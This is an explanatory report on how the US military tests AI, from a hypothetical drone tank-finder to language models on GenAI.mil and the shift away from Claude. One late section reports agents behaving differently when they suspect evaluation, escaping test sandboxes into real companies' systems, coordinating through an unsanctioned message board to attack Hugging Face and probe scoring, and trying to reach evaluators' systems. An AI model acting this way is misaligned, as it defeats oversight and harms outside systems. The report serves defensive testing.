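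Testers can get some use from unlabelled footage. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, mirroring a picture of a road should mirror the marks the software places on it. If a mark disappears, the software has made a mistake in one of the two versions. The method cannot detect an error that occurs in both.

### Rules before results

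A pass rule specifies how many trials the testers will run, what counts as an error and how many errors they will allow. A stop rule specifies when they will stop testing early. Some stop rules protect people, as when a test director grounds a drone that approaches the edge of the range. Others save effort by ending the test once the software has failed. If the protocol allows one error in 4,750 trials, the testers can stop after the second error, and the developers can start looking for the cause.

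The protocol also needs a rule for discarding trials. A broken camera makes a trial useless for judging the software, but testers who have already seen the results may find camera faults mainly in the trials that went badly. Someone who has not seen the software's output should decide which trials to discard.

The Department of Defense warns that setting evaluation criteria too early can interfere with the repeated redesign that machine learning requires. It also expects officials to sometimes accept a system that falls short on one requirement because it exceeds another and can still do its mission. A reasonable compromise is to leave early experiments flexible and freeze the rules before anyone opens the independent test set. If officials later relax a threshold, they should record why and test again with new images. Otherwise they may be adjusting the requirement to fit the result.

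Finally, the protocol specifies how to record residual risk. A useful entry gives the condition, the measured error rate and its uncertainty, the likely harm, the safeguard, the official who accepts the risk, and the date that acceptance expires. For the tank finder, one entry might record that the software misses about four tanks in ten under snow, that crews will search snowy ground by eye, and that the commander accepts this risk until the next version. The record should also list untested conditions, such as smoke, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a good one.

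### Four layers of testing

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) divides testing into four overlapping layers that cover the model, its integration into a system, the people who work with it, and the whole capability on representative missions. Developers may have to return to the first layer if a problem appears in a later one.

Testing the model alone is cheap and fast. Testers can run thousands of images through the tank finder overnight and measure its errors for each kind of vehicle. They can also train it several times on the same data, because chance in training may produce a different model each time. If one version finds 92 percent of the tanks and another finds 81 percent, the developer's best result is weak evidence of how the next version it delivers will perform.

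Integration tests can reveal faults that appear only when the model runs with other equipment. The developers may have to compress the model to fit the drone's small computer, which can change the errors the model makes. The software may also pair each picture with a position recorded half a second later, so if the drone flies at 40 metres a second, a correct detection will appear 20 metres from the tank. The CDAO recommended adding components step by step and testing after each addition, because the cause of a fault is much easier to find when only one thing has changed.

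Tests with people show whether the intended users can make good decisions with a working system. Even when the software puts the correct mark in the right place, an analyst may overlook it on a crowded screen or misunderstand its confidence score. Engineers are poor substitutes for ordinary users in these tests because they already know what the display means.

Operational tests show whether the system helps a unit accomplish its mission. An accurate detection may still arrive too late if the analyst has to wait for a busy radio channel while the tank moves. An opposing unit can also change its tactics once it notices what attracts fire. But operational tests are expensive, include few trials and make it hard to trace a failure to its cause, so they cannot replace the earlier layers.

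A system can produce a good outcome for the wrong reasons at any layer. For example, a tank detector that relies on tracks in the mud might do well throughout a wet exercise but fail on a paved road. The Department of Defense wants testers to check whether a decision was made for valid reasons, which may require equipment inside the system to record what influenced the decision.

### The testing rules for weapons

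The testing rules in Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons regardless of how the military buys them or whether the Pentagon's central test offices oversee them. If the army built the tank finder into an armed drone that suggests targets to an operator, the drone would be semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from senior review, but it would still have to meet the testing rules.

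The Department of Defense requires realistic developmental and operational tests of such weapons, repeated cyber tests, and analysis of unexpected behaviour. Tests must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy with new data, though the directive sets no time limit for doing so. For the drone, testers could give the engineers pictures of a newly disguised tank and time how long they take to deliver a corrected version that passes its safety tests.

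When the software changes after the initial operational test, testers must check the critical safety features and look for new "operating states", such as a new way of searching or attacking. They must test any new states as the operational test office directs. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole weapon. For example, an update might allow a drone to attack a tank while returning to base. Returning and attacking are both old states, but the move from one to the other is new, and the crew may assume that the drone is harmless once it has turned for home.

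### Simulation and its validation

Simulations let testers try conditions that are too rare, dangerous or numerous for live trials. Testers of a drone, for example, can place a tank beside a school bus in a thousand kinds of light, or simulate an enemy with far more jammers than the test range has. They can then fly the real drone in the conditions that caused problems in simulation.

To validate a simulation, testers compare its results with those of live tests under matching conditions. They should record the simulation's prediction before each live test and include conditions in which it predicts the system will fail. If the simulation predicts that the software will miss 10 percent of tanks in haze and the software actually misses 40 percent, testers should not rely on the simulation for haze, even if it is accurate in clear weather. They cannot assume that a simulation that matches live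 results in daylight will also match them in darkness. According to the Department of Defense, existing methods cannot validate a simulation for conditions where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly.

Learned software makes simulators harder to validate because it may react to details that people ignore. A simulated field can look convincing to a pilot but have an unnatural texture that changes what tank-detection software finds. The military therefore needs to revalidate simulators it has already approved for conventional equipment. The most faithful simulation runs the system's actual software on its intended processor, since a substitute may hide important failures. The government can do this only if it has bought the right to use the software.

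Testers can limit the cost by searching widely with a fast, simple simulation, checking suspicious cases with a more detailed one, and using live trials to check both simulations. They should not simply add simulated trials to live trials when calculating an error rate, because a million simulated pictures may all share the same mistake. Testing with the simulator that produced the training images can also make the model's score too high, because the model may have learned that simulator's peculiarities.

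In early 2025 the Department of Defense, summarising the CDAO's framework, said simulations were not yet ready for testing AI in realistic missions. They were still useful for finding possible failures, but a protocol based on this assessment would need live trials before anyone could claim that a brigade can use the system.

### Limits while the system runs

Some failures will escape every test, so engineers can also limit what the system does in use. In run-time assurance, a monitor runs beside the learned model and switches to a simpler system when its checks suggest the model is unreliable. The simpler system performs less well but more predictably. The monitor may check whether the input differs from the training data, whether the output is unusual, or whether a tiny change in the input would alter the answer. For the tank finder, the backup could be an analyst who searches the unmarked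 video.

The monitor needs testing too. The Department of Defense wants testers to confirm that it detects trouble in time, that switching works in both directions and that the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, fatigue and slow reactions matter, because an analyst who has watched an automatic display for six hours may not be ready to take over within seconds. The red team can also look for ways an enemy might deliberately trigger the monitor and deprive the brigade of its tank finder.

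Simple limits are easier to check because testers can examine them as ordinary software. For example, engineers can program an armed drone not to fire outside a mapped area or after a set time. Such limits reduce the possible harm, but the drone could still mistake a bus inside the area for a tank and fire on it.

A shut-off function also works only if someone notices the problem, has a working link to the system and acts before the harm occurs. A useful test therefore measures the time from the first bad detection to the moment the system stops, with the radio link jammed in some trials. If operators take 40 seconds to stop an attack that lasts 20, the safeguard fails even though the button works. Manual 5000.101 requires test organisations to support monitoring functions after fielding, such as automated alerts, disengagement and a return to an earlier version.

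### Testing for over-reliance

Many of these safeguards depend on people doubting the software at the right time. The CDAO considered trust calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches its performance. Testers can check this by comparing how often analysts accept marks with how often the marks are right in each condition. Suppose 98 percent of the marks are right in the desert and only 60 percent on farmland. Analysts who accept nearly all marks in both places are relying too much on the software over farmland, while analysts who reject most correct marks in the desert are relying on it too little there.

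The testers also need a comparison group that works without the software. Analysts who find 80 percent of the tanks unaided might find 90 percent of those the software marks but only 50 percent of those it misses, because they stop searching once the marks appear. An average over all the tanks could hide the drop on missed tanks.

Testers can measure whether analysts catch errors by putting known false marks into realistic video. Testers should hide the false marks among many correct ones and run full shifts, since analysts who expect an error every minute will be unusually alert. The Department of Defense advises testing under fatigue, boredom and heavy workloads. The CDAO also wanted training assessed on representative troops instead of engineers or specially chosen "golden" crews. It wanted measures of awareness that go beyond asking people how well they understood the situation.

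These tests measure people at one stage of experience. Analysts who are cautious in their first week may become less attentive after months of seeing correct marks. The CDAO therefore suggested evaluating users as well as the software after fielding.

### Where red teams and audits fit

A red team can help before the system is finished. While the planners are writing the claims, it can point out enemy tactics they have forgotten and examine how training images reach the developer. It can attack the model as soon as one exists, then the integrated drone, including its network. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported in March that the department now has separate instructions for some of this work. The largest exercise should come after integration but early enough to leave time for repairs and a second attack. Members of the team can then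 advise or play the opposing force in the operational test.

Audits are most useful at points where an undetected mistake would spoil later work. Before training begins, auditors check the source of the images and whether the contract gives testers access to the model. Before the main measured test, they check that the developer has not seen the independent images and that the pass criteria are dated. The formal operational test readiness review suits an audit too, because officials already examine earlier results, remaining risks and certifications there. Just before fielding, auditors compare the version on the drones with the version that passed.

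The Department of Defense recommends keeping a table of upcoming decisions and the data each will need. The table can also show which tests the testers will run once and which they must repeat after each redesign. A programme that plans only one test of each kind will probably run out of time if the first model performs worse than expected.

Each confirmed red-team finding should become a repeatable test. Otherwise the developer may fix the weakness in one version and unknowingly reintroduce it in the next. Testers need to save the exact sensor data, because a nearly identical scene may produce a different answer. For the patterned roof panel, they could collect pictures of many panels from several heights, give the developer half and keep the rest hidden. The repair passes only if the software also handles the hidden half and still passes the older tests.

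The hidden half becomes less useful with repeated use. If the testers report detailed results after every attempt, the developer can adjust the model to the hidden pictures without seeing them. Manual 5000.101 calls for the independent test set to grow over time, which helps, but the testers should also occasionally replace the cases that developers have effectively learned.

### The protocol for the tank finder

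With illustrative thresholds, the main part of the tank finder's protocol might look like this:

| Claim | Test | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software rarely marks civilian vehicles | Independent images from many separate scenes, with results for each vehicle type and terrain | 95 percent confidence that it marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 in each approved terrain | Head of developmental testing |
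| The drone's computer works as well as the laboratory's | The same images on both computers, then flights over surveyed vehicles | No test fails on the drone that passed in the laboratory; 95 percent of marks within 10 metres | Programme's chief engineer |
| Two human checks stop false marks | Hidden false marks during full shifts by ordinary crews | 95 percent confidence that the checks together stop at least 99 percent | Service test agency |
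| Known disguises do not hide tanks | Saved red-team cases, half of them unseen by the developer | At least 80 percent of disguised tanks found | Head of developmental testing, with cases from the red team |
| The brigade can hit tanks before they move | Field exercise against a unit that hides and jams | Fire arrives in time for 70 percent of detected tanks | Service test agency |
| The drones carry the tested version | Inspection of drones chosen at random | No mismatches | Independent auditor |

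Giving each claim a single owner makes it harder for two offices to lose track of a failed test. The owner must produce the evidence whether or not it is favourable, so the developer should not own any of these claims. To meet the third row, testers would need about 300 false marks without a miss, spread over many shifts and crews. If that is impractical, the army has to accept less confidence, improve the software or restrict its use.

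### Different priorities for different systems

The assurances a buyer wants depend partly on the type of system. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) explored this in a tabletop exercise at five regional meetings in 2025, described in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026). Participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems during an escalating conflict. One system jammed enemy signals, another was a swarm of surveillance vehicles, and the third helped commanders make decisions, including on the use of force. For each system, participants chose three of ten assurance measures.

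The table shows the percentage of votes that seven of the measures received, averaged so that each region counts equally:

| Measure | Electronic warfare | Surveillance swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier responsible for consistent reliability | 19 | 20 | 14 |
| Repeated performance reviews | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| Repeated legal reviews | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| Access to training data and test records | 12 | 15 | 13 |
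| Digital forensics after incidents | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Buyer's full control of maintenance | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Independent third-party review | 5 | 2 | 7 |

For the swarm, participants favoured reliability and performance, which fits a system that must coordinate its movements in changing conditions. For decision support, they gave more weight to legal review and the ability to reconstruct what happened. A protocol for the tank finder could therefore require logs of what the analyst saw before each approval. Later in the exercise, participants also wanted decision-support screens to show commanders whether civilians were present and to define figures such as a "success rate".

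Afina concludes that participants emphasized maintenance and long-term support most strongly and consistently for electronic warfare. The votes do not clearly support this, because control of maintenance did slightly better for the swarm. Maintenance received 17 percent of the electronic-warfare votes in Africa but only 3 percent in Europe and North America, where independent review was more popular. In West Asia and the Middle East, participants linked their wish for control to the region's reliance on government laboratories and to fears of outside interference. Many who wanted full control admitted that their states lacked the staff to maintain such systems.

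Small differences in the table mean little. Judging by the percentages, only eight or nine people voted in the Latin American and Caribbean meeting and about ten in the European and North American one, so a single vote in either meeting could shift a measure's average by almost a percentage point. Afina warns against treating the votes as regional positions. A low share also does not mean that participants thought a measure unimportant, because each had only three votes and was preparing for an imaginary war. Some participants were interested in independent review but worried about secrecy, and suggested using vetted reviewers, other government bodies or parliamentary committees.

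## Does the evidence still hold for general-purpose models that are often updated?

The tank finder's protocol works because the army can define one task and keep the software unchanged during testing. A commercial language model may have thousands of tasks, and its maker may replace it before the tests are finished. Test results for such a model hold only for the version, settings and tasks tested, so the military has to repeat the tests after each significant change. The Pentagon has published a good deal about the security checks on its newest models but almost nothing about how accurately the models do military work.

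### Why language models strain the usual method

Testers need a stated use, but GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, serves many uses. It had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and more than 2 million people used it in one week in September (Graham, 2026). Some fill in travel forms, while others do much harder work. Nine writers from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, and the Pentagon told Congress that a much larger staff traditionally needs six to nine months (Military Times, 2026). This comparison measures speed, and to judge quality, testers would have to count the errors in the order and find out how many the writers caught. Good results on travel forms would not help them judge the order.

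People who use military AI already see large differences in how well it works from task to task. Paul Damchik, an adviser on Army intelligence, said in November that AI had "really earned its place" in target recognition but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). This is one official's opinion, without error rates, but it is a reason to approve a model for each task separately.

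Results also depend on how a user words a request and on what is added to the model, such as hidden instructions, stored documents and search tools. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, the Department of War said that connecting the model to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", or false statements presented as fact. If that is right, Gemini is a different system for testing purposes when it has no search tool, or has one that covers only military documents.

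The vendor controls the training, and a military customer may see little of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, worries that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or deliberately train it to give false answers. As with any backdoor, no practical number of tests could rule this out. The military's version may also differ from the public one. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that by February 2026 three vendors had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. Published tests of how reliably the public products refuse dangerous requests may therefore not apply to the versions that troops use.

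Even a vendor's own figures can change. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI kept changing Astra's published results after launch. An official who copies a score into an approval file should record the date and exact version beside it.

Testers also have little time, because the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Michael says the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". If full testing takes six months, the report may describe a model that the vendor has already replaced several times.

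### Testing before ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil

The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's AI company's Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) is the fullest public account of the preparation. Work on the military version, ChatGPT Mil, began in February. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it arrived almost two months later.

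For the security work, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, built the computing environment, and the NSA looked for ways that attackers might get into it or the model might get out. The teams who prepare a model also have to track users' permissions, compile the data it will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. A former defence official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous".

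*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both models received clearance at Impact Level 5, a cloud-security standard that covers sensitive but unclassified information. In December the Department of War said this certification made the platform's tools "secure for operational use". Even if it does, a secure model can still give a planner the wrong number of spare engines. The department's launch announcement for ChatGPT Mil lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among its uses, but it gives no error rate for any of them and does not identify the version of OpenAI's model. Nextgov refers to months of security testing, but officials did not disclose how many people took part, what they found, or whether anyone measured accuracy on military tasks.

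Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. This lowers the possible harm but does not remove it. For example, OpenAI suggested using the models to reconcile supply and maintenance records, where an error could leave a unit without working vehicles. The range of uses will also grow, because the department plans to add features to ChatGPT Mil, which started with chat, files, projects and customised versions that users set up themselves. Added features can change which tests are needed. For example, a tool that can send a supply request needs different tests from one that only drafts it.

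The public record on Grok is more troubling. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary citing a Wall Street Journal report that a classified NSA review had found security concerns with Grok that other models did not share. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the newspaper that the model was more vulnerable to data poisoning. Warren asked whether the department had tested or evaluated Grok at all before agreeing to its use in classified systems. Her letter relies on press accounts of a secret review, and the company may have fixed the problems before August. The later security clearance shows that officials accepted Grok's environment for unclassified work, but not how they resolved the NSA's concerns.

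Members of Congress were still seeking basic information in the autumn. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that the ranking members of two House committees had asked for a closed briefing on topics including vendor contracts and cybersecurity safeguards.

### Moving classified work away from Claude

Claude was for some time the only large language model publicly known to run on the military's classified networks, where it was part of the Maven Smart System. Anthropic insisted on contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave itself six months to stop using Claude. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

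Tests of possible replacements began three days after the declaration, at the start of March, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Twenty-five "power users" in five theatre commands, who already relied heavily on the department's AI tools, compared models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. The tests were still under way in late May. A senior official said the aim was to find the models that best supported military operations. Early results showed that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that tailoring prompts to each model helped improve its results. The official did not describe the tests, declined to share metrics or interim rankings, and said the department might publish its final evaluation.

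Twenty-five experienced users can learn a lot about which model is helpful, but they are less able to show that serious errors are rare. Suppose each of them had tried 40 prompts on one model and seen no serious error. By the zero-failure rule, those 1,000 clean trials would support a claim of fewer than about 1 error in 330, but only if the trials were independent, which 40 prompts from one person seldom are. Experts who adapt their prompts also measure a model near its best, while a tired staff officer will write less careful prompts. Because the testing took place outside Maven, it could not reveal faults in the connection between Maven and a new model.

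The department began deployment before the tests ended. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026), Michael said in March that the department had deployed OpenAI's model in the previous few weeks. He considered the leading models largely interchangeable and expected minimal disruption because "the workflows are very similar". DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies agreed in May to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". One purpose stated in the announcement, which Breaking Defense (2026) quoted, was to improve decision-making in complex operations.

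Users can switch easily between models that fit the same workflow, but those models can make different mistakes. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Claude's users had learned over months which of its outputs to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, feared that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. If so, users could perform worse with the new model for a while, even if it was more accurate than Claude.

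Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). As evidence that the change had gone well, he said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. Preference matters because staff avoid tools they dislike, and speed matters too, but neither measures accuracy. People may well prefer a fluent guess to an answer of "I don't know". A better comparison would give each model the same few hundred past intelligence questions with known answers, then count the errors and the share that analysts caught. The department may have done this in secret, in which case it could publish the error rates without revealing the questions.

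### What general reliability tests tell a military user

Without military results, an official might turn to public tests of commercial models. One of the most relevant is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which uses 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics to measure both a model's knowledge and its ability to recognise the gaps in that knowledge. The researchers' firm, Artificial Analysis, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. This is how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

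The rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59 percent means that the model gives wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it does not answer correctly and declines to answer the rest. Suppose it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It then gives about 18 wrong answers to the other 30, so about a fifth of its 88 answers are wrong. A second model that answers only 50 questions correctly but has a rate of 11 percent gives about 56 answers, and a tenth of them are wrong. A planner who can look up missing facts elsewhere may be better off with the second model.

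Officials can use these scores to decide which model to try first and whether to require users to check every fact against a source. They cannot treat the scores as an error rate for GenAI.mil, because the questions cover civilian subjects and a search tool or a different setting could change the results. Nobody outside the programme can match ChatGPT Mil to a particular score, either, without knowing which version it runs.

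*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by researchers at Google, examines a different weakness, inconsistency on easy questions. One of its 544 questions is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86 percent when the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small, scattered errors can cause a drop of this size. A model that has a 97 percent chance of being right on each independent try gets five in a row right about 86 percent of the time.

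For a military user, the single-try score is the better guide when a question will be asked once, while the consistency score is better for a procedure that thousands of clerks will repeat in their own words. Neither score measures how often models fail at ordinary office work, because the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. An officer should therefore be more careful when asking a model to count lorries in a photograph than when asking it to summarise a memo.

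A supply office could use the method with little effort. It might pick one real task, such as finding the number of broken lorries in a brigade's maintenance table, word the request in five ways and run each version ten times. If 46 of the 50 answers are right and all four errors come from the same wording, the office can give its staff a standard request that avoids that wording. If the errors are spread across the wordings, a standard request won't help, and someone has to check every total.

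### How models and agents behave under test

Testers also assume that a system behaves the same way in a trial as in service. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a new model often considered that it might be under evaluation. A model can do this without acting differently, but if it is more careful when it detects signs of a test, good results will overstate how safely it behaves in use. This matters most in tests of conduct, such as whether an agent respects limits on its access, and less when testers count errors in a supply table.

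Testers can make trials harder for an agent to recognise by using recorded tasks from real offices, with their misspellings and missing attachments. They can also compare test results with logs from service. If an agent breaks its access rules in 1 of 1,000 test tasks but in 5 of 1,000 real ones, the official should rely on the second figure. This comparison is possible only once people are using the agent, so its first users should have limited access and close supervision.

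Several agents made the opposite mistake in 2026 and treated real systems as part of a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the Claude models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

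In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a smaller case in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A configuration error had made one of its cyber tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code it had written on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

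A military test range has more to lose, because its networks may lead to weapons, intelligence or an ally's systems. The cases suggest some precautions:

- Engineers should block every outside connection by default and try to get out themselves before each series of tests. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation is not a barrier.
- Testers should confirm that a task has a solution, since an agent that cannot succeed by permitted means may look for others.
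- The scoring system and its answers should sit on a network that the agents cannot reach.
- Someone outside the test should watch outgoing traffic and have the authority to stop the run.

Isolation makes tests less realistic. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after it found further unintended actions on real websites. Testing an agent that searches the web then requires an imitation web, which costs money to build and may be easier for the agent to recognise as a test. The military may also be unable to copy the industry's remedies. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the government and the companies were keeping their new safety measures secret.

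### Keeping the evidence current

The most direct way to renew evidence is to repeat a fixed set of tests, called a regression suite, on every version. Testers should compare individual answers as well as totals. If the old and new versions each get 20 of 500 supply questions wrong, the score has not changed, but 15 of the errors may be new ones that users have not learned to expect.

Judging a model's answers takes much more work than running the tests. If the current version makes serious errors on 2 percent of supply questions, testers need about 1,100 independent questions per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 4 percent in a new version. If an expert takes five minutes to judge each answer, that is more than 90 hours of work for one task. With three vendors, ten important tasks and a new version every month, the judging would occupy about 18 full-time experts.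 That is a small staff for a service with 2 million users, but the experts must know the work, and their units would also need them.

The questions become less useful as a test if developers train on them, so the testers need a private set, like the tank finder's hidden test cases. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would use exclusive data to grade models. In October, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points, which suggests that the models had gained little from seeing the public ones.

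Replacing old test questions can change a model's score even when the model has not changed. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell. A military that updates its test suite should run the old model on the new questions too, or it may mistake a harder test for a worse model. The contract therefore has to keep the old version available long enough to run this comparison.

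Change thresholds save work by matching the amount of retesting to the change. They are separate from the legal question of when a weapon counts as new and from the triggers for another senior review under Directive 3000.09. A reasonable set for a language model might be:

| Change | Minimum retest before general use |
|---|---|
| The vendor blocks one newly discovered attack | The attack and its variants, plus a short set of ordinary tasks |
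| New hidden instructions or a new document search | The full suite for every task that uses them |
| A new version from the same vendor | The full suite and all saved red-team cases |
| A model from another vendor | The same, plus trials with ordinary users who know the old model's mistakes |
| A new power to act, such as sending messages or changing records | A new red-team exercise on an isolated network |

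If the thresholds for retesting are too low, testers spend their time on trivial changes, but if they are too high, several small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. Thresholds also depend on the vendor reporting what it has changed. Asking the model a few dozen fixed questions every day might reveal an unannounced change, but only if the change affects its answers to those questions.

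A Senate bill introduced in the autumn would require more reporting from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to report incidents such as the theft of a model within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the issue is material. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their earlier information was still accurate. These duties would help with security and misconduct, but they might not cover a routine update that made a model worse at reading maintenance tables. More than one new version could also arrive within 90 days. The contract should therefore also require the vendor to give notice of every new version before installing it.

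Staged release limits the harm from errors that the suite misses. Suppose a new version gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation out of 10,000, and 2 million users each have five conversations a week. Releasing it to everyone would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers in the first week, compared with about ten if only 1 percent of users received it. But if users report only one dangerous answer in 20, there is about a 60 percent chance that nobody reports any of the ten and the full release goes ahead. The department also has to run two versions at once and choose a first group that resembles the rest. Power users would be a poor choice because they know how to work around a model's faults.

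Monitoring makes up for some of the missing reports. If reviewers grade 400 randomly chosen answers a week and find errors in 4 percent, the true rate is probably within about two percentage points of that. They could detect a doubling of the error rate within a week or two, but not a problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Reviewers need permission to read other people's work and, on classified networks, the right clearances. They should separately review important tasks that few people perform, since a random sample will contain hardly any of them.

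Rolling back to the previous version is useful only if that version is still installed and someone has decided in advance which results will trigger the rollback. Keeping the old version ready takes computing power and the vendor's cooperation, which a military can lose altogether, as the dispute with Anthropic shows. Michael rightly concludes that the Pentagon should never again depend on one supplier, but a second vendor's model can serve as a backup only if testers have kept the evidence on it up to date too.

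These precautions delay updates, and old models carry risks too. An old version may have a weakness that attackers already know about, or make errors that have been fixed in the new one. Michael argues that staying with a model that had fallen behind its rivals would have left troops worse off. This is a good argument against requiring proof that every new version is safe while leaving the current one in use without further checks. The official should run the same tests on both and compare their errors on the tasks that matter. If the new version is better at supply planning but worse at reading maps, supply planners can switch at once while map readers keep the old one. An urgent security repair can go out after a few hours of testing, provided the full suite follows within days and the old version is ready to be restored if the repair fails.

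## Who decides that the evidence is enough, and how does pressure for speed affect the decision?

When an autonomous weapon needs senior review, three Pentagon officials must agree that the evidence is good enough. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of that review in an emergency. Lower-ranking officials decide on most other military AI, probably including the tank finder. In January 2026 the department's leaders told them to treat slowness as a greater danger than imperfect systems. A presidential memorandum in June called for both faster adoption and rigorous testing.

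### Who accepts the risk

Testers supply evidence but seldom have the authority to stop a system. Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the operational test office judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the testing standards. The CDAO advises the secretary on the weapons' AI and cybersecurity, and the general counsel helps coordinate the legal review. The three officials who conduct the senior review must all approve a weapon before it is fielded, so any of them can block it. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and these officials judge how much confidence is sufficient.

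Weapons exempt from senior review go through the ordinary purchasing rules. For the tank finder, a purchasing official would probably accept the risk that the software performs poorly, a security official would accept the security risk, and a commander would decide whether artillery may fire on its detections. The commander might take the two officials' approvals as proof that the software is accurate, although the security official looked only at the network and the purchasing official assumed that rested analysts would check every detection. In that case, nobody would have knowingly accepted the risk that tired analysts miss the software's errors.

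### Waivers for urgent need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported after the last revision of the directive. For example, if an enemy jammed the radio links to a brigade's attack drones, the brigade might ask for a drone that chooses its own targets and would work without a link, even if it were only halfway through its tests. A waiver would not by itself cancel the directive's testing rules, because the senior review is an additional requirement, but it could remove the step at which three senior officials ask whether the tests were good enough.

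The public does not know how often this has happened. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria or that those that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that in January 2023 a defence official declined to tell civil-society groups whether any weapon had gone through the review. The organisation argued that greater openness would build trust and make monitoring easier.

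The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or its successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.

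This makes it harder to hide a waiver from Congress but does not let Congress prevent one. Troops could use the jam-proof drone for a month before the committees heard about the waiver. The law also does not require the notice to list the tests the army skipped or the failures it already knew about, and a committee would need that information to judge the risk.

### The January strategy

In the AI strategy he issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The strategy lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and it requires them to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

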